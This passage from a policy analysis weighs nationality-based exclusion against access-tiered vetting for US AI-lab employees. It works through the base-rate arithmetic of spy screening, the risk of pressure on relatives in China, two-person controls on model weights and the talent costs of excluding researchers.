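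The various rules would treat three people of Chinese origin quite differently.

| Rule | Chinese citizen on a work visa | Chinese citizen with a green card | American born in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rules | Employer may need a licence | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Security clearance | Not eligible, apart from rare limited access | Not eligible, apart from rare limited access | Eligible, after checks that include foreign ties |
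| June 2026 order | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Senators' January 2026 proposal | Barred | Barred, on the letter's wording | Not barred |

### Pressure on relatives in China

The best argument for treating Chinese citizens differently is that China's government can coerce them through their families, even if they are loyal to the United States. A researcher in California may love the United States and still hand over a file if police in China threaten her parents. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the Senate that China's government has explicit programmes to exploit its diaspora. She added that the United States must protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity while countering these programmes. An employer cannot discover this vulnerability by asking about an applicant's politics, and the applicant may not know about it until someone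 makes a threat.

Citizenship is only a rough guide to who is vulnerable to pressure from the Chinese police. They could pressure a Chinese-born American through her parents in Nanjing, but a ban on Chinese citizens would not cover her. A Chinese citizen whose close family has moved to Canada would lose her job under the ban, although the police could put far less pressure on her. The U.S. government's guidelines for security clearances treat relatives in a hostile country as one concern among many and let officials consider how close the relationship is.

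Excluding a Chinese researcher can also give the Chinese state more power over her. If she loses her job and then her visa, she may have to return to China, where officials can question her about everything she remembers. This objection applies most to excluding people who already know valuable secrets, and is much weaker against refusing to hire someone in the first place.

An employee coerced through threats to relatives abroad may not report it for fear of dismissal. A company can make reporting easier by promising confidential help and a transfer to less sensitive work instead. This will not help everyone, because reporting a threat could endanger the family. A company whose model weights would be worth billions to a thief might reasonably decide that it cannot rely on frightened people to come forward. It would then need to limit what any employee can take, including those with no relatives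 abroad.

### The arithmetic of screening

Spies are so rare that even a good test mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are spies. Its vetting catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- Spies flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Innocent people flagged: 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are spies, and one spy goes undetected. With ten times as many spies, the rate Dean assumed for a leading developer, the company would still flag about 12 innocent people for every spy it caught. In 2003 the US National Research Council used a similar calculation to warn against routine polygraph tests at the weapons laboratories. In its example, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 loyal ones.

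A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 504 people flagged, such a test of the same quality would still flag about three spies and 25 innocent people. But vetting checks tend to make the same mistakes. If the first check flags an engineer for visiting her parents in China each year, the second probably will too.

Filtering by nationality seems like a shortcut. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 employees are Chinese citizens. The table compares four policies when two of the five spies are Chinese citizens and when four are.

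| Policy | Spies stopped if two are Chinese citizens | Spies stopped if four are Chinese citizens | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 4 | 4 | About 500 flagged |
| Test only Chinese citizens | 1.6 | 3.2 | About 50 flagged |
| Exclude Chinese citizens, test nobody | 2 | 4 | About 1,000 excluded |
| Exclude Chinese citizens, test everyone else | 4.4 | 4.8 | About 1,000 excluded, 450 flagged |

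In this example, testing only Chinese citizens produces far fewer false alarms for each spy caught, because spies are more common in that group. But at least 94% of the people flagged are still innocent, and this approach misses roughly two to three of the five spies.

Once a company tests everyone, also excluding Chinese citizens stops only 0.4 to 0.8 more spies on average. Roughly 1,250 to 2,500 innocent people are excluded for each extra spy stopped. The case for exclusion is stronger if vetting works badly on Chinese citizens in particular, as the senators argue. If the test caught none of the spies among them, excluding them would stop two or four more.

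All these figures depend on the assumption that spies do not adapt. A Chinese intelligence service that knows an employer excludes Chinese citizens can pay an American instead, as China paid the B-2 engineer Noshir Gowadia. A filter for Chinese citizens would also have missed the Saudi engineer charged with planting a recorder at OpenAI.

### Vetting according to access

Khawam and Schnabel propose concentrating the checks on the people who could do the most damage. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business. The few who can copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation, with continued monitoring. If 200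 of the 10,000 employees were in this last group, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about ten of them.

The proposal borrows from technology control plans, the written procedures that defence companies use to decide who may see what. An AI company would have to adapt them by recording employees' prompts and the model's outputs, since a log of opened files would not show that a model had generated controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel cite a weapons-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar certain transfers, which depend instead on a person's "substantive contacts" with particular countries.

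Nationality would still matter under the plan. The law would still require companies to get licences for some Chinese employees and might require them to keep those employees out of certain weapons tests. Questions about travel and contacts would also fall more heavily on people with families in China, as they did in the search for the W-88 leak. The plan is fairer than a ban mainly because an investigator can clear someone after looking into their contacts, while a ban would exclude them for their nationality whatever the investigator found.

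California law makes it harder to vet staff. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a person's character or background must tell the person, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that, with the help NSPM-11 offers, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

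Secrecy would protect informants but make mistakes harder to find. An engineer who lost a job because of a secret recommendation would have no report to correct. If the government advises companies on whom to trust, a right of appeal to a cleared official outside the original investigation would be a modest safeguard.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Some defences work without guessing who the spies are, so they do not depend on employees' nationality or relatives. If two employees must approve any copying of model weights, a spy needs a partner. With five spies among 10,000 employees, the chance that a randomly chosen second approver is also a spy is about one in 2,500. The real protection is weaker, because a spy may deceive the approver or find a way around the rule.

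Leading developers already use several such controls. Anthropic said in 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI had begun keeping some projects secret from employees who were not working on them, required fingerprints to enter certain rooms and blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them. In 2024 the newspaper had reported that Google and OpenAI were vetting staff and applicants more strictly. In April 2026 two senators asked nine AI companies how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

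Access limits do little to protect training methods that researchers already know. Companies can tell fewer people about these methods, which slows research, or they can vet the people they tell. Vetting therefore matters more for training methods than for model weights.

### What exclusion would cost

American AI companies employ many researchers born in China but do not publish the numbers. According to an unconfirmed list that circulated in July 2025, half of the 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team came from China. Khawam and Schnabel report that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

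They also say that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. If both figures described the world's top researchers, at most 11% of them would be both educated and working in China, but the think tank Carnegie China more recently found that 40.6% of leading AI researchers worked there in 2025. MacroPolo, the source of the 38% figure, had earlier given that number as the share of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 who had studied in China as undergraduates. That share is probably more useful here, though it covers universities as well as companies.

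The Carnegie study shows a large change in where leading researchers work. The figures below come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which summarises the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

| Place of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |

The American share could have fallen without researchers leaving the United States. If the total number of leading researchers grew by more than about 36% over those three years, more of them worked in America in 2025 than in 2022. The Information attributes the change to Chinese researchers increasingly staying at home. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Binyi Yang, described both a push from the United States and a pull from Chinese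 companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The data end before the June 2026 order, so they don't measure its effects.

China has had less success than the United States in attracting foreign AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. The United States therefore has far more to lose than China if both countries turn away each other's researchers.

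Keeping Chinese researchers out would not stop China from training its own. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study by Stanford and its Hoover Institution, which found that China now produces researchers for its best models who never studied, worked or published abroad, and that it also regains people who spent years in American institutions. The finding about homegrown researchers weakens the argument that American training is what keeps China competitive. The return of others from America gives some support to worries about what they take with them, though most of what they take is skill they may legally use.

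Companies can lose staff over their public statements as well as through restrictions on whom they employ. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, soon after Anthropic called China an "adversarial nation" while tightening its ban on Chinese-owned customers. He wrote that he disagreed with the company's statements about China, that this accounted for about 40% of his decision, and that he believed most of his colleagues disagreed with them too. One researcher's account doesn't show how common such departures are. Yao also joined another American developer, so his departure was a loss to Anthropic but not to the United States.
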